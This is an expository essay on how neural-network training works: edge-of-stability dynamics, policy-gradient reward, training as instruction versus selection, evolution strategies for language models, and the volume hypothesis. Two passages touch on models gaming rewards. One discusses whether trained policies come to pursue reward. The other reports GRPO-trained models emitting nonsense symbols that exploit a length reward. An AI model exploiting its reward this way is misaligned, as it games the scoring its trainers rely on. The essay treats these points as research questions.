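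The two-weight network can show how training recovers. With a step size of 0.04, the limit is 50, and the network starts above it at a = 0.55 and b = 4, where the sharpness is about 65. The loss begins at 0.08 and rises at each of the first seven steps, to 22.2. Four steps later it is 0.003, and the weights settle near 0.76 and 2.65, where the sharpness is only about 30. The network recovers because the slope for b is the error times 2a. A step cuts b by a lot when the prediction is too high, because a is then large. When the prediction is too low, a is smaller, so the step adds little back to b or even cuts it again. The swings therefore reduce b, which lowers the sharpness.

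Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give the general version. If the weights have swung a distance x from their midpoint w̄ along the steepest direction u, the slope there is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄),

where S is the sharpness. The second term changes sign with x and produces the swinging. The third contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides, and because each step goes against the slope, it lowers the sharpness. Larger swings lower it faster.

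They then average out the swings to obtain an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which they call the central flow. When only one direction is unstable, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the variance of the swings, set to whatever value keeps the sharpness at 2/η. The loss never rises along this path, and across several network designs the path stayed close to real training. So there is a sense in which training descends steadily, though it applies to averaged weights rather than to the weights that the network has at any given step. The derivation is informal, covers only training on the whole data set and becomes less accurate at large step sizes. It also takes the tendency of sharpness to rise as given, without explaining it.

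Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, proposes an explanation of why training ends up at 2/η, based on an exact relation. A step lowers the loss only if the curvature along that step is below 2/η. Adding this up over K steps gives

Σ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K),

where dₖ is the k-th step and rₖ the average curvature along it. The total fall in the loss is limited, so if the weights keep moving by large amounts, the average curvature has to approach 2/η. The condition matters. In the one-weight example at a step size of 0.1, the squared steps add up to only 1, and the curvature stays at 4 although 2/η is 20. The relation still holds, since 1 × (20 − 4) = 2 × 8. It leaves open why the weights of real networks keep moving so much.

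### Batches and language models

Engineers almost never train on the whole data set at every step; they use batches. In small image networks, Andreyev and Beneventano's *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) found that with batches, the sharpness of the full loss levels off below 2/η, where η is the step size, and lower still for smaller batches. The curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's slope, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η instead. The paper distinguishes this effect from ordinary noise, which makes the weights jitter even where the loss is nearly flat. If noise is the only cause, a larger step size only increases the jitter, whereas at the edge of stability it makes the weights leave the region.

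Sharpness takes a lot of computation to measure in a large language model. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, instead try steps of several lengths along the planned update and find the shortest one that raises the loss. In GPT-style models that they trained themselves, curvature measured this way rose and then fluctuated just below the limit. In saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, the curvature dropped early and then rose for the rest of training. The step size was shrinking over that period, which raises the limit, so a model at the edge would be expected to show this rise, but the rise does not show that the model was at the edge.

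Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, report that early training moves from sharp regions to flatter ones, which they call contrary to the earlier findings. They worked mainly with models of 93 million and 170 million weights. Their result helps explain why engineers start with small steps and gradually lengthen them. When Zhou and colleagues cut this warm-up to 16 training steps, the loss spiked or stalled. The disagreement with earlier findings may be partly about timing, since Kalra and colleagues also saw an early drop in sharpness. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level where it would settle and the step size leaves room for the increase.

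The step size can also affect what a network learns. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge of stability, then made two copies and halved the step size for one. The copy with the original step size stayed at the edge, and it made faster progress on mislabelled images and on artificially exaggerated ones, but slower progress on typical images. The benefit for the exaggerated images nearly vanished when each was altered in a different random direction, and the whole effect weakened in tasks with more classes.

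"Training descends the loss" is therefore true over long stretches of training but often false of a single step, even one that uses all the data. The step size also keeps training away from some regions where the loss may be just as low, although the loss function does not include this restriction.

### What is optimised, and by what

The update rule uses only the slope at the current weights. It does not compare alternative updates, as even a random search would. It also contains no estimate of where later steps will lead, so when training passes through a rise in the loss and comes out somewhere flatter, the rule has not traded a higher loss now for a later gain. Kalra and colleagues' measurement is closer to a search than the training they measured, because it tries several step lengths and compares the results. Flint's broader definition of optimisation fits training better, since the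 two-weight network recovered a good fit after its loss had reached 22.

By that definition, the system that optimises includes the training program, the data and the changing weights. The network itself need not represent the loss. The two-weight network consists of two multiplications, and the correct answer, 4, exists only in the data that the training program reads. The program computes the error outside the network, uses it to change the weights and discards it. A large network could come to represent something like its loss, as the inner optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues describe would represent an objective, but researchers would have to establish that separately by finding the representation in its activations.

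### Reward as a multiplier

In reinforcement learning the data contain no correct answers. The network, called the policy, assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in a situation s. The training program samples an action, and a person or a scoring rule gives the result a number, the reward R. The simplest policy-gradient method then makes the update

w ← w + η·R·∂log π(a|s)/∂w.

The derivative gives the change that would make the sampled action more probable, and the reward multiplies that change. Suppose a policy has one weight and chooses action A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.5 when w is 0. The derivative is then 0.5. If the program samples A and the step size is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of A to 0.512, a reward of 10 raises it to 0.622, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Many methods first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of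 recent rewards, so a reward of 1 makes A less likely if that average is 3.

Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" and Sam Ringer's "Models Don't 'Get Reward'", both from 2022, conclude from this that a trained policy should not be assumed to seek reward. Reward is a number in the training program that sets the size and sign of an update. The policy does not normally receive it as an input, so it is misleading to say that a model gets reward as a dog gets a biscuit. Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led to that, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the AI later finds out what the button does, it will not necessarily try to press it, because training has strengthened computations about rubbish and none about buttons.

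One reply is that these updates, averaged over the actions the policy might take, equal the slope of the expected reward. The training process therefore optimises reward in the same local sense in which other training lowers a loss. Turner can accept this, since the essay's title is a claim about what the trained policy pursues.

A harder objection to answer is that a policy may come to pursue reward even though nothing forces it to. Across many tasks, a policy that works out what the scoring rule favours could earn more than one with a separate habit for each task, and the updates would then strengthen it. The AI in Turner's example never pressed the button during training, but if it had done so once by accident and the press had counted as a reward, the formula would have made pressing more likely. Whether a policy comes to pursue reward depends largely on which actions it happens to sample,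 and on whether small changes that each earn more than the last can produce a reward-seeking policy.

Some systems do represent reward explicitly. A system may choose its actions using a second network that learns to predict future reward, and a language model's prompt may explain how its answer will be scored. So although the policy-gradient formula undercuts the inference from "trained with reward" to "wants reward", whether a particular policy pursues reward depends on its mechanism. If it does, changing its internal estimate of what will be rewarded should change its behaviour.

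### Why a mechanism exists and how it works

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that "training optimised it for this task" explains why a network has the form it has, much as swimming explains why fish have fins, but leaves open how the network works. This explanation does not require the network to represent its objective. They discuss networks that learned to categorise objects in photographs, without any data from brains. The activations of these networks predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain at least as well as models fitted directly to such responses. Cao and Yamins infer that the task is so hard that any system with a broadly similar architecture must take a similar form to master it.

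Cao and Yamins call the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions the contravariance principle. If every system that can do task A can also do task B, but not the reverse, then fewer systems can do A, which they acknowledge is a tautology. It doesn't follow that the systems that can do A work alike inside, and that has to be checked case by case. Méloux and colleagues' small networks give the principle some support, since fewer explanations fitted the networks that had to compute several functions. Cao and Yamins also accept that the explanation fails when a task has many unrelated solutions, because the one we observe is then an accident of history. In a companion paper, they treat the "how" question separately and argue that some neural networks are good models of the brain's mechanisms at a suitable level of abstraction.

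In "What does it mean to understand a neural network?" (2019), the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code, which specifies the architecture, objective and learning rule, may be the most compact explanation we can get, and they conjecture that the same holds for brains.

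Although the code is shorter than a list of weights, the weights also depend on the training data, which are not short. Usually, the only way to predict from the code how the network will respond to a particular image is to carry out the training. Dennett's observer avoids simulating a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life by working out the best chess move, but this explanation offers no similar saving of effort. It also does not identify the procedure the network uses. A hundred lines of code that reward correct chess moves could produce a network that looks ahead or one that relies on heuristics.

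Even the two-weight network needs both kinds of explanation. The objective explains why the product of its weights is 2, but not why the weights are 0.76 and 2.65 rather than 0.5 and 4, which fit the data equally well. The individual values depend on the starting weights and the size of the training steps.

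## Whether training is instruction or selection

Gradient descent uses each batch of data to calculate how every weight should change. This resembles what biologists call instruction, in which the environment directly shapes the change. In the rival process, selection, variants arise first, without regard to what will prove useful, and the environment keeps some of them. Biologists have often explained living things by instruction, and in several famous cases they were wrong. Some people have concluded from this history that nothing really learns, and others that neural networks evolve instead of learning.

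### Antibodies and bacteria

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign molecule, its antigen. Animals can make antibodies to molecules that none of their ancestors encountered. Gary Cziko, in *Without Miracles*, describes three successive explanations. Paul Ehrlich's theory of 1900 implied that an animal inherits the information for every antibody it could make. The template theory held that the antigen acts as a mould that shapes the antibody. This theory relied on instruction, and it couldn't explain why antibodies made later in a response usually bind better than earlier ones. Niels Jerne then proposed that the body produces a huge variety of antibodies at random, and that an antigen only causes it to make more of those that happen to fit. In the modern version, the cells that make the fitting antibodies also mutate as they multiply, so repeated rounds of selection improve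 the fit.

An experiment can sometimes distinguish instruction from selection. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria, each from a few cells, and then exposed them all to a virus that kills bacteria. Most cultures had few survivors, but some had a great many. This is the pattern expected if resistance came from chance mutations before exposure, because a mutation that happened early would have passed to many descendants. If exposure had made some bacteria resistant, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors.

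In 1967 Jerne listed these cases, together with the origin of species and the production of certain bacterial enzymes. In each, biologists had first proposed instruction and later found selection. He suggested that the same might happen with the brain: "perhaps learning is not learning either".

### An argument against learning

The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini turned this suggestion into a thesis in 1989. Roughly, the argument has these steps:

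1. Learning, in the traditional sense, is instruction: the environment passes structure to the organism.
2. Wherever biologists have found the mechanism behind apparent instruction, it has been selection.
3. Selection can only pick from what is already there, so the organism must have had the pattern beforehand.
4. Linguists have independently reached a similar view of grammar. A child hears too little to work out the grammar of a language, so she must be born with most of it, and experience only fixes a few open settings.
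5. Nothing therefore matches the traditional idea of learning, and science should stop using it.

The first step depends on how we define learning. By the functional definitions that Lövdén and colleagues describe, a child who speaks Italian after growing up among Italians has learned it, whatever happened in her brain. If we accept one of those definitions, the argument shows at most that learning works by selection. The second step extrapolates from a few biological systems to the brain, which may work differently.

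The evidence about grammar is also in dispute. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, accepts that what children hear isn't enough for them to learn universal grammar (the principles that Noam Chomsky takes all languages to share), but denies that anyone has shown the same for learning in general. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, doubt that what children hear is too limited even for learning grammar, citing estimates of several million words a year.

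Cziko rejects the third step, although he favours selection as much as Piattelli-Palmarini does. Animals inherit pieces of antibody genes, which their cells shuffle and mutate, rather than a finished set of antibodies. Most of the antibodies that could result will never exist. Having the parts of something is different from having the whole, just as someone can know the 35 or so written characters used in *Macbeth* without knowing the play. Cziko quotes one estimate that at least 99% of the genes in mice and humans are the same and serve the same purpose. If rearranging inherited parts never produced anything new, we would have to conclude that mice have innate knowledge of human language.

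On this view, learning still occurs, and selection explains how. Repetition matters because one round of selection can only return a variant that already exists. If the survivors vary again, later rounds can produce forms that were absent from the first population.

Several earlier theories had applied this pattern beyond biology. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that all new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. "Blind" means the variants arise without knowledge of which will succeed, though they need not be equally likely. B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, in which an animal acts in various ways and repeats the actions that bring rewards. Harnad agrees that this resembles Darwin's theory, but says it explains little until we know how an animal must be built to learn from rewards. Gerald Edelman, who had worked on antibodies, later proposed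 that the brain selects among varied groups of neurons.

Cziko admits possible exceptions to the view that learning works by variation and selection. A dog that learns to salivate at a signal seems to be instructed by its environment. Neural networks without randomness may also learn without variation and selection, but only within a fixed architecture, which researchers change by trial and error. Ordinary training still leaves the architecture fixed, but this limit has mattered less than Cziko expected, because gradient descent has produced networks that translate and play chess within it.

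### From random variation to the gradient

Although gradient descent calculates its changes and evolution does not, the two can move weights in the same way. Suppose each member of a large population of networks has a single weight, w + ε, where ε varies at random with an average of zero and a variance of s². Each network leaves copies in proportion to its fitness, F. The average weight among the copies is then

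w + E[ε·F(w + ε)] / E[F(w + ε)],

where E stands for the average over the original population. If s is small, F(w + ε) is approximately F(w) + ε·F′(w), where F′ is the slope of F. Since ε averages zero and ε² averages s², the top of the fraction is about s²·F′(w) and the bottom is about F(w). The average weight therefore moves by about

s²·F′(w)/F(w) = s²·d(log F)/dw.

Gradient descent on the loss L = −log F makes exactly this change if its step size is s². The same holds for each of many weights if they vary independently and by the same amount. Otherwise, the change is skewed towards the directions in which the population varies most.

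As a check, let log F = −(w − 3)²/2, so that the fittest weight is 3, and start at w = 0 with s = 0.1. The slope of log F is 3, and the formula gives a movement of 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the exact answer is 3s²/(1 + s²), or 0.0297. The difference comes from the curvature of log F, which the formula leaves out. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) derives a general version that includes curvature, and relates selection to Newton's method, which optimises using both slope and curvature.

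The approximation fails when the variation is large. At s = 2 the formula moves the average to 12, far past the optimum of 3, while exact selection moves it to 2.4. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) studies a biological model in which the average trait moves by its variance times the slope of log mean fitness, and finds that the average can overshoot the peak, then oscillate or diverge, if the variance is too large for the curvature. Gradient descent does the same when its steps are too long. Exact selection avoids this in the one-weight example because it only reweights existing variants and favours those nearest the optimum.

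The same example supports Cziko's point about repetition. If s is 0.1, a population of thirty will rarely include a weight above 0.3, so selection within it will not produce a weight near 3. But if each new generation varies by the same amount around the new average, the average moves about 1% of the remaining distance to 3 in each generation and passes 2.9 after roughly 350 generations.

*Direct From Darwin* (2026) reviews more elaborate results of this kind. Kucharavy and colleagues turn a model from population genetics into an algorithm that, in a limit, becomes equivalent to gradient descent on batches. Frank writes the change in a system as a force multiplied by a metric, plus a bias and noise, and obtains natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian updating as special cases. But the fact that gradient descent fits such a general equation is weak evidence that it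 works by selection.

### What the equivalence leaves out

The formula describes how the average of a population changes, but it does not show that gradient descent carries out the same procedure as selection. An intervention of the kind that causal abstraction relies on shows the difference. If someone removes every variant with a weight above the current average before selection takes place, the average must fall, even when higher weights are fitter. Gradient descent does not allow this intervention because it has no variants to remove.

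Gradient descent keeps one setting of the weights and changes it, rather than rejecting some settings and keeping others as selection does. Unlike a single setting, a population can also split. Suppose a weight of −3 is as good as a weight of 3, and every value between them is worse. A population that starts around 0 may split into one group near −3 and another near 3, and its average, still near 0, will describe neither group. Gradient descent that starts slightly above 0 moves towards 3.

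The largest omission in describing training as selection is where the direction of each change comes from. In the two-weight network that predicted 6 instead of 4, one backward pass calculated slopes of 12 and 4 from the error, the input and the network's weights. A method that can only test variants would have to find those slopes by trying changes. If it tested one weight at a time, a billion weights would need about a billion runs, whereas backpropagation finds all the slopes with roughly the computation of a few runs.

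The answer for neural networks therefore depends on the training method, as this table sets out.

| Process | What varies before the result is known | What the data or environment supply | How the change comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | No set of rival candidates | The correct next token | Backpropagation computes a slope for each weight |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | The network's outputs | A score for each output | The score multiplies the slopes for that output |
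| Evolution strategies | The weights | A score for each variant | The program averages the variations, weighted by score |
| Natural selection | Genomes | Differences in survival and reproduction | Fitter genomes leave more copies |

Next-token training is instruction by the usual definition, because the data directly shape each change to the weights. Chance plays a part, since the starting weights and the order of the batches are random, but the program does not generate alternatives and keep those that do well. This is a more limited kind of instruction than in the template theory, according to which an antigen carried the shape that the antibody would take. A training example contains no weights, and the change it causes depends on the network as well as the example.

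Policy-gradient training is closer to Skinner's theory. "Selection" fairly describes what happens to the network's outputs, since those that score well become more likely, but the program still computes the change to the weights.

### Evolution as an analogy for training

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman recommends comparing training to human evolution, and a model's use of its prompt to human learning. Training is slow, needs far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, and can erase an old skill while adding a new one. People learn from a few examples or an explanation, and a model can likewise pick up a task from its prompt. Buckman mentions the equivalence with selection in a footnote, and regards backpropagation as a far more efficient way to calculate the same update.

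These parallels mostly concern speed, the amount of data and where the results end up. They would hold whether or not training involved variation and selection. They also don't rule out that gradient descent is learning, since training normally satisfies both the functional and the structural definitions. Buckman concedes that the analogy is imperfect because language models have more weights than human DNA could encode, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby.

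Evolution changes genomes, which influence how a brain grows and learns, while gradient descent changes the weights that the network uses to produce its answers. An engineer who controls the data therefore has more direct influence over a network's behaviour than evolution has over what a person comes to want, but still can't choose which internal mechanism will produce that behaviour.

Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and artificial networks both fit themselves to the world by brute force, without aiming to discover its underlying rules. They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, all with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range accurately but failed outside it. They compare the network to an organism that may die outside the niche to which its species has adapted, and the training objective to a selection pressure.

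They call this fitting "blind" because the update rule contains no theory of sine curves or of anything else in the data. Gradient descent isn't blind in Campbell's sense, though, because the slope indicates which small changes will reduce the loss before the program makes them. Their table of parallels also pairs the overproduction of varied organisms with the dense sampling of varied experience. This parallel does not make training a selection process, because the variety in the second case is in the training data, not in rival versions of the network.

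In online discussions of AI safety, some people divide things that are good at achieving an outcome into products of selection and systems that predict. Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug through selection, whereas a hacker can work out in advance how to break into a computer. On this view, gradient descent is a form of selection. They warn that if we treat a selected system as though it had planned its behaviour, we may wrongly assume that the behaviour is intentional, or expect it to carry over to new situations better than it will.

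Critics of classifying training as selection object that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no competition and no rejection. Defenders reply that gradient descent and selection both improve things locally, with little or no foresight, and that we can picture gradient descent as choosing the best of all the small steps it might take. They are right about foresight, but the program never evaluates the steps it doesn't take, so the choice among them exists only in the description. The warning about overinterpreting trained networks still holds, because it depends only on the lack of foresight.

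### Training language models by perturbation and scoring

Engineers can also train a network by actually varying its weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports doing this with all the weights of language models that had already gone through ordinary training, the largest with 8 billion weights. The method makes thirty copies of the model and adds different random noise to every weight of each copy, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Each copy attempts the task and gets a score. In the form given by Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, the program then makes the update

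θ ← θ + α·(1/N)·Σ zᵢεᵢ,

where θ is the full set of weights, N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i before scaling to its small size, zᵢ is that copy's score relative to the group, and α is a step size. A copy that scores above average pulls the weights towards its noise, and one that scores below average pushes them away.

This satisfies more of the strict definition of search than gradient descent does, because the program generates candidates and evaluates each one. However, it does not choose among them. It discards all thirty copies and starts the next round from a model that combines their results. On average, the unnormalised update follows the slope of the expected score over the distribution of perturbed models. The method needs no backpropagation, which saves memory.

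The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can use 28, 3, 4 and 52 to make 44, as 52 − (28 − 4)/3. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across the models. With the same number of scored attempts, the policy-gradient method PPO gained 17.9 points. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, gained 21.3 or 21.4, depending on how many answers it compared. On the smallest model, with half a billion weights, evolution strategies reached 14.4% accuracy, while PPO and GRPO both reached 0.3%.

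Surprisingly, thirty variants are enough. If a billion weights all mattered equally, the average of thirty random perturbations would be almost at right angles to the true slope, with a cosine of about √(30/10⁹), or 0.0002. Earlier work on much smaller networks used populations of 10,000 or more. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* suggests that fine-tuning a language model may depend on relatively few directions in the space of weights. Good variants may also be common near the weights of an extensively trained model. In most of the models, the sizes of the weight changes were close to what a random walk would produce, even though accuracy had risen a great deal. This would make sense if most of the movement were noise in directions that hardly affect the task.

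Another experiment rewarded a model with 7 billion weights for giving answers as short as a reference answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the experimenters added a penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies scored about as well without the penalty, produced no such nonsense, and varied much less in score between runs. The paper's explanation is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which creates many chances to produce a symbol that exploits the reward. Evolution strategies varies the weights once per response and favours regions where nearby models also score well, so an exploit that works only at one exact setting of the weights has little influence. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts.

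A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage of evolution strategies on Countdown. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons across two small models and four sets of problems. On Countdown, GRPO scored 56.4% and evolution strategies 53.0% with one model, and 37.6% and 15.2% with the other. They mention differences in the GRPO code, the training settings and the evaluation as possible reasons for the discrepancy, so the original result may partly reflect how well each team had tuned GRPO.

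Abdi and colleagues also found that one model lost some of its existing ability when trained with evolution strategies. It reached nearly its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds, but as training continued, its accuracy on an unrelated test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% from its best level. Under GRPO, that accuracy stayed stable. After 500 rounds, the total change in the weights was about a thousand times larger than with GRPO, which had left around 95% of the weights almost untouched. The researchers attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes.

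Ba and colleagues dispute that explanation. They traced the improvement to a small subset of the larger weight changes and found that the model could keep most of its other abilities under suitable settings. They think overfitting to a small training set better explains the earlier result. Their findings agree with the idea that most of the weight changes are harmless noise, but don't show how to tell in advance which settings are safe.

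Their own comparison showed a different trade-off. GRPO gave larger average gains in the chance that a single answer is correct, while evolution strategies did better on the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 answers is correct. On the easier of two training sets, in 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO left the model worse on both these measures than it had been before training. Repeated policy-gradient updates tend to concentrate probability on answers that were already likely, so rarer correct answers appear less often. Both methods optimised the same reward, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the reward alone.

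## Whether training builds solutions or finds ones already nearby

Evolution strategies may need so few variants because good ones are already common near a trained language model's weights. Something similar might be true of training from scratch. A network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many settings of the weights fit that data perfectly, but their performance on new data can vary greatly. Gradient descent tends to end at settings that generalise, meaning they also do well on new data. Either it favours those settings, or they are so common that almost any method would find one.

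An experiment can distinguish between these possibilities. A program sets all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. Researchers compare the networks that fit with networks that gradient descent trained on the same examples. If the randomly set networks do just as well on new data, the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) already makes good solutions common, and gradient descent mainly locates them.

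### Guess and check

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues named this procedure guess and check. They used it to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up much more volume than those that fit the data but don't generalise well. The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability that a random draw lands in it.

The procedure is practical only for tiny data sets. Suppose we label n images "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. Any network we draw has a 1/2ⁿ chance of matching all n labels, which is 1 in 1,024 for 10 images and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten equally likely labels instead of two, the chance for 30 images is 1 in 10³⁰.

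Labels that follow a simple pattern can be much easier to fit. For example, suppose a network has two weights, w and b, and outputs yes for a number x when wx + b is above zero. The training data are ten evenly spaced points from −0.9 to 0.9, labelled yes if positive and no if negative. If we draw w and b uniformly between −1 and 1, the network fits all ten points when w is positive and the absolute value of b is less than w/10, which happens 1 time in 40. Every network that fits will also classify new points correctly, unless they lie between −0.1 and 0.1. No setting of w and b fits labels that alternate between yes and no. Drawing weights at random until they fit the data generalises well here because the architecture can only express labellings with at most one boundary between yes and no.

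Larger architectures can express far more labellings, but random weights may still produce simple ones much more often than complicated ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews an argument that this would be enough for networks to generalise. The argument considers guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training examples. If each draw produces the right function with probability 1/1,000, it takes about 1,000 draws on average to reach that function, so guess and check tests only about 1,000 wrong ones. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits n random examples with probability 0.9ⁿ. With 110 examples, the chance that any of 1,000 such functions fits is below 1%, and the calculation doesn't use the number of weights.

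Pakman and colleagues also think that the volume hypothesis explains little by itself. Whether a solution generalises depends on the new data as well as on the network, so saying that good solutions are common nearly restates what needs explaining. A bias towards simple functions, by contrast, is a property of the architecture and the way the weights are drawn. If the task is also simple, this bias implies that good solutions fill a large volume of weight space.

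### What the comparisons found

Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to the choice of starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were drawn between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check 82.8%. When the starting weights were scaled in the usual way, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed.

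In these networks, multiplying every weight in a layer by ten multiplies both output scores by ten. This doesn't change which score is higher, so the scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check. It matters to gradient descent because the slope of the loss shrinks as the correct answer's lead over the other grows. When the correct answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 and the size of its slope with respect to the lead is 0.27. When it leads by 10, both are about 0.00005. Large starting weights therefore bring training almost to a halt as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, even if the boundary between the digits runs very close to some of those images.

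Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training images, but almost all of them then got better at classifying new images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gradient descent only locates a typical solution. Wider networks did better with gradient descent and about the same with guess and check. Deeper networks always did worse with guess and check, and did either worse or the same with gradient descent, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Their experiments covered only two categories and at most 32 training images, because guess and check soon becomes too slow.

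In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) chose a problem simple enough for proofs, which is to recover a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements. In a low-rank matrix, all the rows are combinations of a few basic rows. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one has the first row (1, 2) and a second row that begins with 3, the missing entry must be 6. The network's output is a product of weight matrices, with or without simple functions between them.

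They proved that guess and check gets worse as the weight matrices get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the measurements. Roughly, a product of very wide random matrices has nearly independent entries, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can do well on such problems, so the method of training matters in these cases. But they also proved that guess and check approaches perfect recovery as the number of layers grows, provided there are no functions between the layers and the product is suitably scaled. This is probably because a product of many random matrices tends towards rank one, so random draws are already simple. Depth has the opposite effect here from what Peleg and Hein found with images.

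Evidence for the volume hypothesis came from larger data sets. Pakman and colleagues describe work from 2026 by Yang and colleagues, who estimated how well the weight settings that fit the training data perform on new data. In many cases, the most common performance was similar to or better than that of well-tuned gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and tested amounts in between. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and sorted pictures of digits or clothing into ten categories.

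With 600 pictures, nobody could wait for guess and check to succeed. Instead, a program wandered through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It kept a running score for each combination of accuracy on the training pictures and accuracy on new ones, raised the score whenever it met that combination, and tended to refuse moves towards combinations with high scores. This pushed it towards rare combinations, including a perfect fit to the training pictures. Once it was visiting all the combinations about equally often, the scores showed how common each one was. (Physicists call this the Wang–Landau algorithm. The longest run took 645 hours.)

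The table shows accuracy on new pictures for the smallest network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data.

| Training pictures | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

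The accuracy gap between random solutions and gradient descent narrows with more data, and Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles the earlier results. They found the same general trend in two other networks, with some exceptions. But the gap was still there at 600 pictures, and it would tend to narrow anyway as both methods get closer to 100%. The ratio of errors rose on digits, where random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 pictures and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing it fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The amount of data may well explain part of the disagreement, but these experiments don't show that gradient descent stops mattering once there is enough data.

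### How rare a trained network is

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) started at the trained weights of a language model, Pythia 31M, and measured how far they could move in many random directions before the model's predictions changed by more than a small amount. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region in which the model behaves almost identically. They put the chance that a random draw of starting weights would land in that region at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

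If this estimate is even roughly right and no other good region is vastly larger, guess and check will never find a language model. The estimate doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, because it covers only one region around one model. The hypothesis compares the volume of good solutions with that of bad ones, and both could be tiny.

To make such a comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, one normally and the other to fit its training images while doing badly on a separate set. The second classifier generalised worse and ended up in a smaller region, as the hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, its region was larger than the first classifier's, and it became smaller only at around 30,000 steps, when the second classifier began to overfit. The measurements are also uncertain, because a region may extend very far in a few directions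 that contain most of its volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose improved the method by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

They reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, which says that training picks among networks that fit the data strictly in proportion to volume. Within a single region, gradient descent concentrates the weights faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it doesn't sample the region evenly. They find it more plausible that volume determines which region training reaches.

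### Lottery tickets

An older line of research looked for solutions inside the untrained network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, removed the connections with the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values. When they retrained this smaller network, it often matched the full one, sometimes with less than a fifth of the connections. It did worse when they gave it new random starting values. They concluded that a large network succeeds because it probably contains a small part that happens to have good starting values, and they compared this to buying many lottery tickets.

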